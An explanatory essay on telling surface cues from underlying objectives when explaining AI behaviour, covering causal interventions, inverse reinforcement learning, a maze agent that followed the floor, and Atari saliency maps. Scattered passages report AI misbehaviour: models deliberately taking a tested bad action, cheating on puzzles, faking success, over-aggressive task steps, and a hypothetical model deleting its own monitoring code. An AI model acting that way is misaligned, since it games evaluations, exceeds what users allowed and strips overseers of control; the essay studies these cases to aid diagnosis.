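# Surface cues and underlying objectives in explaining what AI systems do

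## What it takes to say why an AI system did something

Attributing an AI system's behaviour means claiming that a particular factor caused it, such as a word in the prompt, a colour on the screen, a belief about the situation, or a goal picked up in training. Companies act on such claims because a misread instruction needs a different fix from a system that works against its users. The claims are hard to check. Engineers may know a modern system's architecture, algorithm and training data and still be unable to tell from them why it acted as it did, because its internal numbers are set by training rather than being written by hand.

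*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes an agent in a grid maze that takes a shortest path to a square labelled x from wherever it starts. The agent may get a reward only at x. Or it may also get a smaller reward at another square, y, and so choose a path through y when several are equally short. Both explanations fit every step the agent takes. If the walls were moved so that x was eleven steps away and y only four, an agent rewarded only at x would still go to x, while one rewarded at both might settle for y. An observer who had seen the agent only in the original maze couldn't tell which to expect.

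Square x is a surface cue, an observable feature of the input, setting or output that accompanies a behaviour and may or may not cause it. An objective is a simple factor that explains what a system brings about across many different situations. The term does not imply that the system consciously wants anything. A confounder is a third factor that makes two things vary together although neither causes the other. An intervention consists of deliberately setting one factor, independently of the rest, and measuring how the behaviour changes. Moving the walls of the maze is an intervention.

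### Seeing and setting

Causality researchers, most notably Judea Pearl, use notation that distinguishes observing a factor from setting it. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among the cases where X happened to be x, and P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y when someone sets X to x.

Suppose a chatbot refuses every harmful request and grants every harmless one. Half of the requests it gets are harmful, and the word "test" appears in 90% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones. The word has no effect on the chatbot's decisions, but someone who counts refusals could mistake it for a powerful trigger, because the chatbot refuses 90% of the requests with the word and 10% of those without it. Inserting the word into randomly chosen requests, or deleting it from all requests, leaves the refusal rate at 50%. Harmfulness is the confounder, so P(refusal | word) is 0.9 while P(refusal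 | do(word)) is 0.5.

With C for the confounder, and sums that run over its possible values c, the two quantities are:

P(Y | X = x) = Σ P(Y | X = x, C = c) · P(C = c | X = x)

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y | X = x, C = c) · P(C = c)

The two formulas differ only in the last term. The upper one gives harmful requests extra weight because seeing the word is evidence that the request is harmful. Inserting the word by hand provides no such evidence, so harmful requests keep their ordinary share in the lower one. To compute the lower quantity from observations alone, an analyst has to have thought of C and measured it. An analyst who inserts the word at random needs to do neither, which is the main argument for experiments.

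Sometimes no amount of observation can settle why an AI system did something. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020), a technical report from the AI company DeepMind, describes a red agent and a blue agent in a corridor, where both step left or right at the same instant. One leads and picks its direction at random. The other copies the leader within the same step, apart from a random move a tenth of the time. Watching them leaves the probability that blue leads at 0.5, whether their steps match or not. The researchers then forced red to the left. If blue went right, the probability that blue leads rose to 0.823, because a copier would rarely fail to follow. If blue also went left, it fell only to 0.361, because a leader would go left half the time by chance. A single intervention therefore gives some evidence about which agent leads, and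 more interventions would strengthen it.

Déletang and colleagues distinguish a further kind of question, the counterfactual, which concerns what the agent would have done on this occasion if one thing had been different. An analyst with a simulator can rewind the episode, change that thing and watch what the agent does. Without a simulator, the answer depends on what the analyst knows about similar agents, and there is no meaningful answer if there is no suitable comparison group.

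### Two directions of error

An observer can attribute an AI system's behaviour to a visible feature when a hidden variable or an objective caused it. The maze agent in the next section almost always collected its reward, but it steered by the floor. In a subtler case, reported in the Alignment Forum post *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, Lindner and colleagues saw Google's Gemini models recognise that a scenario was testing for a particular bad action and then take that action on purpose. A reader of the scenario would blame the temptation it contains, but the models acted at least partly because they recognised the test, which the prompt had not instructed them to do.

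Observers also make the opposite error, inferring a hidden motive from behaviour that an ordinary feature of the setting explains. The same post describes work by Singh in which Gemini 3 Pro was explicitly told to use only one specified tool and broke that instruction when the tool was corrupted, which looks like deliberate deception. The behaviour disappeared once the instructions covered what to do if the tool failed.

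The post lists ten such alarming behaviours with benign explanations, and its authors believe that closer investigation has usually found one. But they admit that they want to emphasize the point, and ten examples picked for that purpose do not show how often alarming behaviours are benign. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many studies of human-like misalignment need stronger evidence before they can support critical safety decisions. Neither argument shows that the next alarming case will be harmless. Sensational reports of motives that were not there also make a later, real case harder to believe.

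### Why behaviour alone cannot decide

The oldest exact results here come from inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to infer from an agent's behaviour the reward it is maximising. A reward function assigns a number to each state of the world (in some versions, to each action in each state). A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) found that a given policy is usually optimal for a large set of reward functions.

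Their condition for optimality, which Amin and Singh restate, shows why the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere, is consistent with any behavior. Let R be the list of rewards, P the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the agent's policy, and γ a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Then V = R + γPR + γ²P²R + … is the total reward that the agent can expect from each starting state. Let Pₐ be the same table for an agent that takes action a in every state. The policy is optimal exactly when PV ≥ PₐV in every state and for every action a, meaning that no single change of action leads on average to states with higher V. If R is zero everywhere, V is zero too, so both sides are zero and the condition holds for every policy, including the one the observer saw.

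More observation never rules out the zero reward. Amin and Singh accept this ambiguity. They also accept that doubling all rewards or adding a constant to them doesn't change behaviour, so (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) describe the same incentives. They try to remove the ambiguity between x alone and x with y by choosing new environments. If the experimenter can rearrange the world at will, this takes only a few experiments, and the number grows with the logarithm of the number of states. The experimenter first offers the agent pairwise choices to identify the best and worst states. Then, for each remaining state, the experimenter offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds until the agent switches.

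Real experimenters have less freedom, so another simulation let the experimenter only build walls on a ten-by-ten grid, with one square worth 10 and five squares worth 1. The best estimate obtained from a single maze was still off by more than 5 for the value of at least one square.

Other papers narrow the set of possible rewards with assumptions about how the agent chooses. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) assumes that the agent sometimes takes every action that is optimal for it, so any action it never takes must be worse, which rules out the zero reward. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) considers agents that choose partly at random but are more likely to choose an action the better it is. How often such an agent picks an action is therefore evidence of how good the action is. If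 an observer sees the agent pursue the same reward under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, the observer can work out the reward up to a constant.

All of this assumes that the agent is good at achieving its goals, or falls short in a known way. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. The observer knows the complete policy π and looks for pairs (p, R) with p(R) = π. For any policy and any reward function, such a planner exists, because p can be the planner that ignores its input and always outputs π.

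The usual escape is to prefer the simplest explanation. They show that it fails here, taking simplicity as the length of the shortest program that produces the pair. Among the simplest pairs for any policy are these:

- a reward of zero everywhere, with a planner that produces π regardless;
- a reward of 1 for whatever action π takes and 0 for every other, with a planner that grabs the largest immediate reward;
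- the negative of that reward, with a planner that grabs the smallest.

Flipping the sign of both the reward and the planner takes almost no extra code, so any sensible pair of reward and planner has a counterpart of about the same complexity with the opposite goal. If one account says the maze agent wants x and plans well, its counterpart says the agent wants to avoid x and is disastrously bad at it. This result assumes a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one can make any pair look short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but do not prove, that the pair a human would endorse is more complex than these degenerate ones, because it has to record how strong each bias is and in which situations it applies.

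Each of these pairs reproduces the whole policy, so they all agree on what the agent will do in every state, and the choice between them doesn't matter for predicting the agent as it is. The choice does matter when something about the agent changes. If both twins became better planners, one would reach x faster while the other would stay away from it. People want this kind of forecast about AI systems because the systems get more capable with every generation. The choice also matters because nobody who studies a real system has its complete policy. They have some runs in some settings, and need an explanation to predict what the system will do in the next one.

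People nonetheless judge each other's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which observation alone cannot supply. Anyone who explains what a language model did makes similar assumptions, such as that the model is fairly competent at whatever it is trying to do. Once such an assumption is in place, experiments can rule out many explanations, but they do not replace the assumption.

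### Four kinds of evidence

Investigators usually start by reading what the system did and, for a language model, its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it answers or acts. This takes little effort and gives them their hypotheses. The *warning shot* post credits Rohin Shah with the argument that this text should be kept readable because, even with an oracle that correctly answered every yes-or-no question about a model, investigators would need the text to find out which questions to ask. But a sentence that comes before an action may not have caused it. Something earlier in the computation may have caused both, which would make it a confounder.

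Researchers can look deeper by reading a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. Activations can hold information that never appears in the output. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that extra training on a narrow subject biases a language model's activations so strongly that simple tools can identify the subject. Such a result shows that the information is present, but not that a given action depends on it. The trace may also be strong partly because the training was narrow, so success on such models is weaker evidence about ordinary ones.

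Prompt editing is the first of these methods that intervenes on the system. The investigator changes one part of the text, runs the model again many times and compares how often the behaviour occurs. Resampling is similar. The investigator keeps a chain of thought up to a chosen point, generates the rest many times and looks at the distribution of outcomes, which helps to locate the step where a long run changed direction. Both methods need an incident that investigators can replay, which requires a saved transcript and a snapshot of the files the model worked on. Even these may not be enough if the model was using live outside services.

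Edits can mislead in ordinary ways, which *warning shot* encountered in its own work. If either of two cues is enough to produce a behaviour, removing one changes nothing, and the investigator wrongly rules it out. An edit may leave traces of what it was meant to remove. It may also change something else, as when cutting a sentence about monitoring might make the scene look less like a test. *Warning shot* advises investigators to conclude little from the absence of a predicted effect unless a positive control has shown that the test could have detected it. A prompt edit also gives no direct evidence of what happens inside the system. It can show that a sentence matters without showing whether it matters through fear of some consequence or through a plain reading of the instructions.

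An investigator can edit a system's activations directly. Déletang and colleagues changed only the environment and the agent's behaviour, but noted that it is also possible to intervene on an agent's internal state. With language models, this is usually done by steering, which means adding to or subtracting from activations to strengthen or weaken an internal representation while keeping the prompt the same. If weakening a representation of "this is a test" changes what the model does, the investigator has changed the supposed cause itself rather than a proxy for it. Strengthening a representation shows only that it can produce the behaviour, while weakening it tests whether the behaviour normally depends on it. However, a direction in activation space labelled "this is a test" may also represent other things, and a large edit can put the network in a state that no real input would produce.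 A careful prompt edit is therefore better evidence than careless steering.

### Whether a model has objectives at all

The word "objective" comes from work on agents with an explicit reward. A language model has no such reward available when it answers, so *warning shot* defines a motivation as any simple factor, easy to put into words, that helps explain what the model does in many different settings. This follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means treating a system as if it had goals because doing so predicts its behavior well.

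They credit the interpretability researcher Jack Lindsey with most of the objection to their own way of talking. A model may be "split-brained". It may hold a belief while processing one word of a text and lack it at the next. One circuit, a group of connected parts in the network, may drive an action while another represents disapproval of it. It may also be unclear whose motive explains the action. A chat model writes in the voice of an assistant character, but factors the character has no access to may guide the underlying network, so one ugly act may be weak evidence of the character's ethics in general.

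They sidestep the difficulty by saying that a motive, in their sense, need not be a single thing inside the model, provided that it explains behaviour in many settings. This works for prediction. It also sets a standard that dramatic attributions often fail to meet, because a factor that explains only one scenario is not yet an objective. They found that Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheated flagrantly on puzzles and that prompting did little to stop it, yet most of the cheating went away when the model played against a human. "It will do anything to win" explains the behaviour on puzzles but not against a human opponent, so the correct explanation must be narrower.

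The reply does not answer everything Lindsey raised. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that simplicity and predictive success are not enough to distinguish a goal from its opposite, so an objective in this sense is a claim about patterns in behaviour and depends on the normative assumptions of whoever describes them. This modest claim is probably as much as the evidence supports.

### Misalignment and mistakes

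Suppose a company catches its model deleting the code that monitors its actions. The model may have been trying to make the program faster, in which case a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. But if the model meant to escape oversight, it will look for a way around the filter, and the company needs stronger and more expensive defences. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* follows Shah and colleagues in calling a harmful act misalignment if the system knowingly went against the user's intent, and a mistake if it did not realise the harm. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper on telling the two apart, also starts from the premise that behaviour alone cannot establish misalignment, because confusion can lead to concerning actions too.

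The definition of misalignment depends on what the system knew, so even behavior with a benign explanation can qualify. One of the post's ten benign explanations concerns Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that took overly aggressive steps to finish its tasks, using methods that users would not endorse. Anthropic's investigation pointed to an excessive drive to complete the user's own goals, not a secret plan. But if the model knew that the user would object, its behavior still counts as misalignment. "Benign" in this list means only that the frightening explanation failed, not that the system's behavior was acceptable.

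Lindsey's objection is also stronger here than it was for motives. "The system knew" assumes a single knower. If one circuit drives the act while another registers that the user would mind, it is unclear whether the system knew, and defining knowledge in terms of useful prediction doesn't settle the question. Investigators instead look for consequences of knowledge, such as attempts to hide what was done, as in the work on Kimi models covered later. A cover-up is strong evidence that the system knew, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that it didn't, since the model may have suspected a test, lacked the skill to hide the act, or been unwilling to conceal it. A capable system with bad aims would also tend to act where an innocent explanation is available.

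Models sometimes work towards the appearance of success when they have not achieved it. The *warning shot* paper questions whether anyone can tell from a single run if this is misalignment or a lack of ability, and allows that the question may have no defined answer at that level. It suggests checking across many runs whether the behaviour becomes more frequent when the task is harder, the oversight is looser or the model's own interests are at stake. If the cause is a lack of ability, the behaviour should become more frequent as tasks get harder, but there is no obvious reason for it to do so as oversight gets looser.

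## A maze agent that followed the floor instead of the reward

Déletang and colleagues built a computer version of the T-shaped maze that psychologists have long used to study animals. The agent moves on a small grid, going up a corridor and turning left or right to reach a reward pill at the end of one arm. The floor is either grass or sand. In the basic version, the pill is always on the left when the floor is grass and on the right when it is sand. An agent that reliably collects the pill may be heading for the pill, or it may be turning left on grass and right on sand.

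The researchers trained two neural networks by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns reward. Agent A trained only in the two matching mazes. Agent B trained in all four combinations of floor and pill, so it couldn't tell from the floor where to go. The experiment assumes an analyst who knows none of this and can only put the agents in mazes and watch. In the experiment's code, Google DeepMind's *agent debugger*, both agents see the whole board from the first step, so if Agent A went the other way, it wasn't because it couldn't see the pill.

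### The causal graph

The researchers describe the maze as a causal graph with four variables. R is the side of the pill, F is the type of floor, T is the end of the maze that the agent reaches, and C is an unobserved confounder. Arrows run from C to R and F, and from R and F to T. No arrow joins R and F because changing one doesn't change the other. In the code, C is a coin toss at the start of each episode between a "sand world" and a "grass world", and the result determines both the type of floor and the side of the pill.

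The analyst wants to know how strongly R and F each affect T. Observation cannot separate the two effects, because the pill's side is linked to the agent's choice by two routes. One is the direct arrow from R to T. The other goes back from R to C, then forward through F to T, and it correlates the pill's side with the choice even in an agent that ignores pills.

### What happened when the pill moved

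For each run, the researchers picked one of the two matching mazes at random, decided at random whether to switch the pill to the other arm, and recorded where the agent ended up. They tested the effect of the floor by randomising it in the same way. They based their estimates on 1,000 runs.

| How the maze came about | Chance that A goes left | Chance that B goes left |
|---|---|---|
| Pill observed on the left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
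| Pill put on the left by hand | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| Floor set to grass by hand | close to 1 | close to 0.5 |

An observer would have seen only the first row, where A and B look the same. In the second row, B goes wherever the pill goes, and A mostly doesn't. In the third row, A follows the floor, while B keeps going to the pill, which is on the left about half the time.

The figure 0.996 is probably the highest estimate the method could produce. The researchers started from a flat prior, which treats both outcomes as equally likely before any runs, so the estimate for an agent that goes left in k of n runs is (k + 1)/(n + 2). If 1,000 runs were split evenly over the four combinations of floor and pill, each combination would have 250 runs, and an agent that went left in all 250 would get 251/252, or 0.996.

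A's choices are almost completely predictable once the floor is known. The figure of 0.536 is close to one half because about half the floors were grass, not because A was guessing.

### The adjustment formula

An analyst who moves the pill by hand measures P(T = l | do(R = l)). Splitting this probability by floor type, with each sum running over the two floors f, gives:

P(T = l | do(R = l)) = Σ P(T = l | F = f, do(R = l)) · P(F = f | do(R = l))

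The causal graph simplifies both factors. Whoever moves the pill overrides the influence of C on the pill but leaves the floor alone, so P(F = f | do(R = l)) is equal to P(F = f). And among mazes with the same floor, the indirect route from pill to choice is closed, since it works only through differences in the floor. Within one floor type it therefore makes no difference whether the pill happened to be on the left or someone put it there, and P(T = l | F = f, do(R = l)) is equal to P(T = l | F = f, R = l). Substituting both gives the adjustment formula:

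P(T = l | do(R = l)) = Σ P(T = l | F = f, R = l) · P(F = f)

As in the chatbot example, ordinary conditioning differs only in the last factor, which here is P(F = f | R = l). That example summed over the confounder itself, but here C is hidden. We can sum over the floor instead because C can affect the agent's choice only through the pill or the floor.

Suppose half the floors are grass and A ignores the pill. A goes left with probability 0.996 on grass and 0.013 on sand, so the formula gives 0.5 × 0.996 + 0.5 × 0.013, or about 0.50. For B, the probability is 0.996 on both floors, so the result is also 0.996. Ordinary conditioning gives 0.996 for both agents because the pill is never on the left when the floor is sand in the matching mazes, so the sand term has a weight of zero.

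The calculation also answers the objection that agent A, which had never met a maze with a left-hand pill on sand, might simply have been confused there. If confusion had made it turn at random in the unfamiliar mazes, it would have gone left in half of them, for a total of 0.5 × 0.996 + 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.75. The measured 0.536 is much closer to what the floor rule would produce. With an even split of floors, it implies that A went to the pill in about 8% of the unfamiliar mazes. If 53% of the floors were grass, the figure would be about 2%. Either way, A kept applying the floor rule in mazes where it no longer worked.

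### Mazes that observation never supplies

The formula uses P(T = l | F = sand, R = left), but the matching mazes never combine sand with left. More runs would only add cases of grass with left and sand with right. Statisticians use the term positivity for the requirement that every combination in the formula have some chance of appearing in the data. When two cues are perfectly correlated, the experimenter has to create the missing combinations.

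Software can hide the missing data. With a flat prior and no data, (k + 1)/(n + 2) equals 1/2, so a program given data only from matching mazes would still report a value for the missing combination. It would estimate the effect of putting the pill on the left at about 0.75 for both agent A and agent B, with half of the calculation based on no evidence. Déletang and colleagues therefore require analysts to start separate runs from the altered state whenever an intervention puts the system in a state it would never reach by itself.

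Observation would have been more useful if the correlation had been slightly imperfect. If one maze in a hundred had broken the pattern, 1,000 runs would have included about ten mismatched mazes, and A would have gone to the wrong end in nearly all of them. Looking at those ten separately would have given an analyst good reason to suspect that A was following the floor. But the overall success rate would still have been around 98%, and an analyst who looked only at that might well have dismissed the failures as noise.

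Even on a small grid, changing only one thing takes some care. The report describes a maze in which reaching either end finishes the episode, but in the version of agent A's maze that Google DeepMind released, only reaching the square under the pill finishes it, so code that moves the pill must also move that square. An agent that turned the wrong way could also walk back and reach the pill in nine of the fourteen steps allowed, so the released test is more lenient towards A than the one in the report.

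The code that changes the floor also has a small flaw. It replaces five tiles at fixed positions, which covers the whole floor in B's maze but leaves the last tile of the empty arm unchanged in A's. This doesn't undermine the finding, because A followed the changed tiles anyway. If A had not responded to the new floor, the leftover tile might have been the reason.

The original report's floor labels are also inconsistent. The description of A's training pairs sand with left and grass with right, while the table of results pairs grass with left and sand with right. The mismatch seems to come from how the code names the arms. On the map, the agent enters from the side and the two arms run up and down. Sand puts the pill in the upper arm, which is on the left for an agent walking in, but the program that analyses the runs labels that arm "right". A reader who combined the training description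 with the table would think that A had learned to go to the wrong side. The conclusion still holds, though, because swapping the names of the two arms throughout doesn't change which cue A follows.

### Memory in the network or in the corridor

The report's second experiment involves a different hidden variable. The maze is again T-shaped, but now a tile of grass or sand at the start of the corridor indicates which arm holds the pill. The agent sees only the squares next to its own, so it can no longer see the tile when it has to turn.

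An agent can solve this by storing the cue in its internal memory. It can also move straight to the wall on the pill's side and follow that wall, so that at the end of the corridor it can tell from its position where to turn. In the released version, the corridor is three squares wide and a path along the wall takes six steps, the same as a path down the middle, so using its position as a reminder doesn't make the agent's route any longer.

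The two agents in this experiment are unrelated to the two above. Agent A has a memory component that carries information from one step to the next. Agent B has no such component, so its choice at each step depends only on what it sees at that step. Both reliably find the pill when nobody disturbs them. A's success doesn't show that it uses its memory, because an agent with a memory component may still rely on its position.

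The researchers waited until the agent had taken three steps, forced its next two moves to push it across to the opposite wall, and then let it continue by itself. The cue stayed the same throughout, so any change in the agent's destination had to come from the push. Changing the cue at the start wouldn't have helped, because that would have changed both the agent's memory and its choice of wall.

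Agent A still went to the arm that the cue had indicated. Agent B usually went to the arm on the side the researchers had pushed it toward. Like moving the pill in the first maze, the push separated two things that always agree in undisturbed runs, in this case the agent's memory of the cue and its position. The push had to come after the agent had seen the cue and moved on, because memory and position can't be separated before then.

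Agent B also serves as a positive control, because the researchers knew that it could not remember the cue, and the push made it fail. The result for A shows only that its memory is enough to find the pill and that it follows its memory over its position when the two disagree. A may still use its position when they agree.

### Finding the cause that is at work

Moving the pill in the first maze was enough to show that A was mostly not steering by it. An analyst can run that test knowing only what the designers wanted the agent to respond to. The test does not identify what the agent responds to instead, and Déletang and colleagues think finding the confounding factor may be much harder than discovering that there is one.

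The researchers knew to test the floor because they had built it into the maze as a decoy. An analyst without this knowledge would have to think of the floor first, and there is no limit to the other possible cues, such as the agent's starting square, the shape of the walls or the number of steps since the episode began. Testing twenty yes-or-no features separately takes twenty comparisons, but an agent may respond only when two features occur together, and twenty features form 190 pairs. The problem is harder in richer settings such as the video game CoinRun, where an agent that seemed to seek a coin turned out to depend on something else.

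Saying that A follows the floor is still fairly coarse, because the code changes five tiles at once. The result does not show whether A responds to all of them or only to one, such as the tile where the corridor meets the arms. To predict A's behaviour in a maze with a patchwork floor, an analyst would have to change the tiles one at a time.

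## Saliency maps and what moves Atari agents

An analyst can't test every cue an agent might be following. A saliency map, which marks the parts of an input to which a network's output is most sensitive by some measure, seems to offer a quicker way to find the right one. In the late 2010s researchers often used these maps to explain agents trained on Atari video games, but some of their explanations failed when other researchers tested them by editing the games.

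### How researchers make a map

A typical Atari agent takes in the last four frames of the game and outputs a number for each joystick action. A gradient map, also called a Jacobian map, highlights the pixels that would change the output most if they became slightly brighter. Greydanus (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, judged these maps to be generally poor and proposed blurring instead. The researcher blurs a small patch of the frame, runs the network again and measures how much the output changes. If f is the network's output, I the frame and Iₖ the same frame with patch k blurred, the brightness of the map at patch k is the size of f(I) − f(Iₖ). Object maps are made the same way, except that the researcher paints over a whole object, such as an enemy, with the background colour.

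Blurring a patch intervenes on the image rather than the game. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, point out that the game would never produce a frame with a blurred patch. The network's response to such a frame may therefore be a poor guide to how it responds in play.

### Reading intentions off the picture

Atrey and colleagues surveyed 90 papers and found 11 that made claims about agents based on saliency maps, 46 claims in all. Every claim assumed that the agent was focusing on the bright regions, and 40 also explained its behaviour. In the racing game Enduro, the bright region moved from the cars to the counter of cars left to pass, and one claim was that the agent "celebrates in advance". Another claim was that an agent in the submarine game Seaquest had mistaken a diver for an enemy, and it is unclear what experiment could show that it had not.

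Only three of the 46 claims came with further evidence. Annasamy and Sycara suspected from their maps that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so they placed an extra pellet next to a path it had followed in training. The agent went past without eating it. They also inverted the formation of ships in Space Invaders, and the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear them. Rupprecht and colleagues suspected that a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface when its oxygen ran low, and in further games suffocation was the main cause of death. All three claims held up, but three are too few to indicate how many of the other 43 would have.

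### From a story to a prediction

Atrey and colleagues made such claims testable by putting them into a fixed form: certain things on the screen are salient, which supposedly shows that the agent has learned to represent something, and that representation produces a behaviour. They then changed the game in a way that should not matter if the claim was right, and checked whether the saliency map changed. They used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets a researcher set the position of every object and then draws the frame itself, so the test frames look like ordinary frames of the game.

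In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. A well-known strategy is to open a tunnel through the wall and send the ball to the bricks at the top. Saliency maps often brighten around a new tunnel, and researchers took this to mean that the agent aims at it. Atrey and colleagues shifted the whole wall sideways, which moved the tunnel but kept it intact. The tunnel became less bright when the wall moved left and brighter when it moved right. The paddle had been on the right, so they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, and the brightness still did not follow the tunnel.

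The general explanation, that the agent recognises tunnels and aims at them wherever they are, failed. A narrower one may still be true, that the agent has learned to send the ball to the part of the screen where its own tunnels usually open. The experiment can't show whether it is, because it measured the brightness of the saliency map and not where the agent sent the ball.

Amidar resembles Pac-Man: the player covers a network of paths while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player's own figure. Since the game runs the same way every time, the agent might have learned to use the score as an index, with each number calling up the next move. The researchers tested this by editing the score in four ways:

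- resetting it to zero every 5 to 20 steps;
- replacing it at similar intervals with a random number from 1 to 200;
- fixing it at one number for the whole game;
- starting it at 3,000 and counting down.

They ran 50 samples and compared the first 1,000 steps. All four edits changed the reward the agent collected, typically because it died early, yet the score stayed about as bright on the map as in normal play. Changes in reward correlated only weakly with changes in brightness on the object map, with coefficients from 0.04 to 0.27, so brightness accounted for at most about 7.5% of the variation in reward. They call all but one of these correlations insignificant in the text, but their table lists very small p-values for three of the four.

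The map correctly showed that the agent reacted to the score, since editing the score changed how the agent played. But the map's brightness didn't indicate which edits would hurt the agent's play most. These results neither confirm nor refute the index explanation. It predicts that the agent will play worse when the score is wrong, but the agent would also play worse if unfamiliar numbers simply disrupted the network.

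A third story came from Amidar maps on which enemies seemed to brighten as they approached, as if the agent were looking out for danger. On the object map, the correlation between distance and brightness ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 across the five enemies, so there was no consistent pattern. On the blur map, nearer enemies were slightly brighter, with correlations of −0.19 to −0.32 for all five. When the researchers moved the enemies by hand, only one of the five still showed a detectable effect, and it was weak. A confounder, perhaps the part of the board where close encounters happen, may have produced the original pattern. The story failed as an interpretation of the maps, though the agent may still have been avoiding enemies.

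### The Pong agent and its opponent

In Pong, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball, and the final score is points won minus points lost, from −21 to 21. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found a shortcut in this game without using a saliency map. They built agents called SCoBots, which list the objects on the screen, compute relations such as the distances between them, and choose an action with a human-readable decision tree. The Pong agent's tree compared the vertical positions of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

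This works because the game's built-in opponent follows the ball up and down with a small delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle was 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may be the more reliable guide.

Saliency maps of ordinary deep networks playing Pong had not revealed a problem. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would hope for an agent that tries to hit the ball past its opponent. Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. The deep agent had averaged 16.4 and the SCoBot 17.2, but both now played at the level of a random agent, which scores −20.7. They also trained SCoBots with the opponent removed from the list of objects. These scored 17.5 in the normal game and could also play against an invisible opponent, so an agent can play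 well without seeing its opponent.

But the networks may have failed simply because they had never seen a game with an invisible opponent. A second test avoids this problem by leaving the opponent on the screen and freezing it after it returns the ball. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, ran this test on agents trained with six algorithms.

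| Algorithm | Score in normal Pong | Score when the opponent freezes |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |

Five of the six agents went from winning to losing badly, although an opponent that stands still half the time should be easier to beat. IMPALA's small drop is within the margin of error, so the shortcut is not inevitable, but IMPALA was already a weaker player than most of the others.

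A final score does not show where the agent moved its paddle. In the maze with the misleading floor, the results were more consistent with an agent following the floor than with a confused one. The equivalent check in Pong would be whether the agent's paddle lines up with the frozen opponent. The SCoBot's decision tree provides similar evidence. For the deep networks, the evidence is the drop in score and how well the shortcut explains it.

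### Right about sensitivity, wrong about purpose

Suppose an agent moves its paddle to the height t = 0.2b + 0.8e, where b is the height of the ball and e is the height of the opponent's paddle. In normal play e is almost equal to b, so t is close to b and the agent returns nearly every ball. Blurring either the ball or the opponent's paddle changes t, so both are bright on the saliency map. If the opponent's paddle is frozen 40 pixels away from the ball's height, the agent aims 32 pixels off and misses, because its own paddle is only 16 pixels tall.

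The saliency map of this agent would be accurate, because the ball and the opponent both influence the output. The viewer wrongly assumes that the agent uses the opponent's position to shoot past the opponent, when the agent uses it to estimate where the ball is. A map shows how strongly each part of the picture affects the output, and agents with different purposes can have the same map. It also describes only one frame, whereas "the agent plays the ball" is a claim about what the agent would do in many situations, including some it has never met.

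Some kinds of saliency map don't reliably show even which inputs a model is sensitive to. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random ones, or trained the classifiers on random labels. Some methods still produced much the same maps, rather like an edge detector, which traces outlines without any training. Only two of the methods they tested fully passed, according to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), but *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) mentions a later version of the test that some of the failed methods pass.

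Atrey and colleagues still consider the maps useful as an exploratory tool for suggesting hypotheses to test by experiment. The map of Amidar drew attention to the score, which few people would otherwise have thought to edit. Greydanus also used maps to find out why weak agents played badly, and one of the untested claims in the survey comes from that work. A Pong map showed an agent responding to little besides its own paddle, and Greydanus concluded that it had overfitted to its particular opponent. The suspected mechanism was a memorised series of moves rather than a habit of following the other paddle, but the map still gave a good reason to test the agent against a different opponent. The Pong maps that highlighted all three moving objects gave no such reason, so a reassuring map is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

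### Small changes to the game

More recent research has concentrated on changing the games rather than on saliency maps. Blüml and colleagues released HackAtari, a set of more than 224 variations on 33 Atari games, most of them meant to make the game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. They took agents trained with the six algorithms on only the original games and tested them on variations of 17 games (12 for C51). Overall, every algorithm did significantly worse on the variations.

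In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, stopping all the cars reduced four of the six agents' scores from between 27 and 34 to almost nothing. PPO fell from 31 to about 8, and only IMPALA improved, from 33 to 35. In Boxing, colouring the player's figure red lowered all six agents' scores from between 77 and 99 to slightly below zero. But when the flying enemies in StarGunner stood still, IMPALA's score rose from about 167,000 to 878,000.

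To check whether the changes made the games harder, the researchers had about 130 people each play one game and then a variation of it. Average scores rose in 13 of the 15 games, including Pong, Freeway and Boxing. Practice on the original probably explains part of the improvement, but the changes that ruin an agent's play seem very unlikely to have made the games much harder for people.

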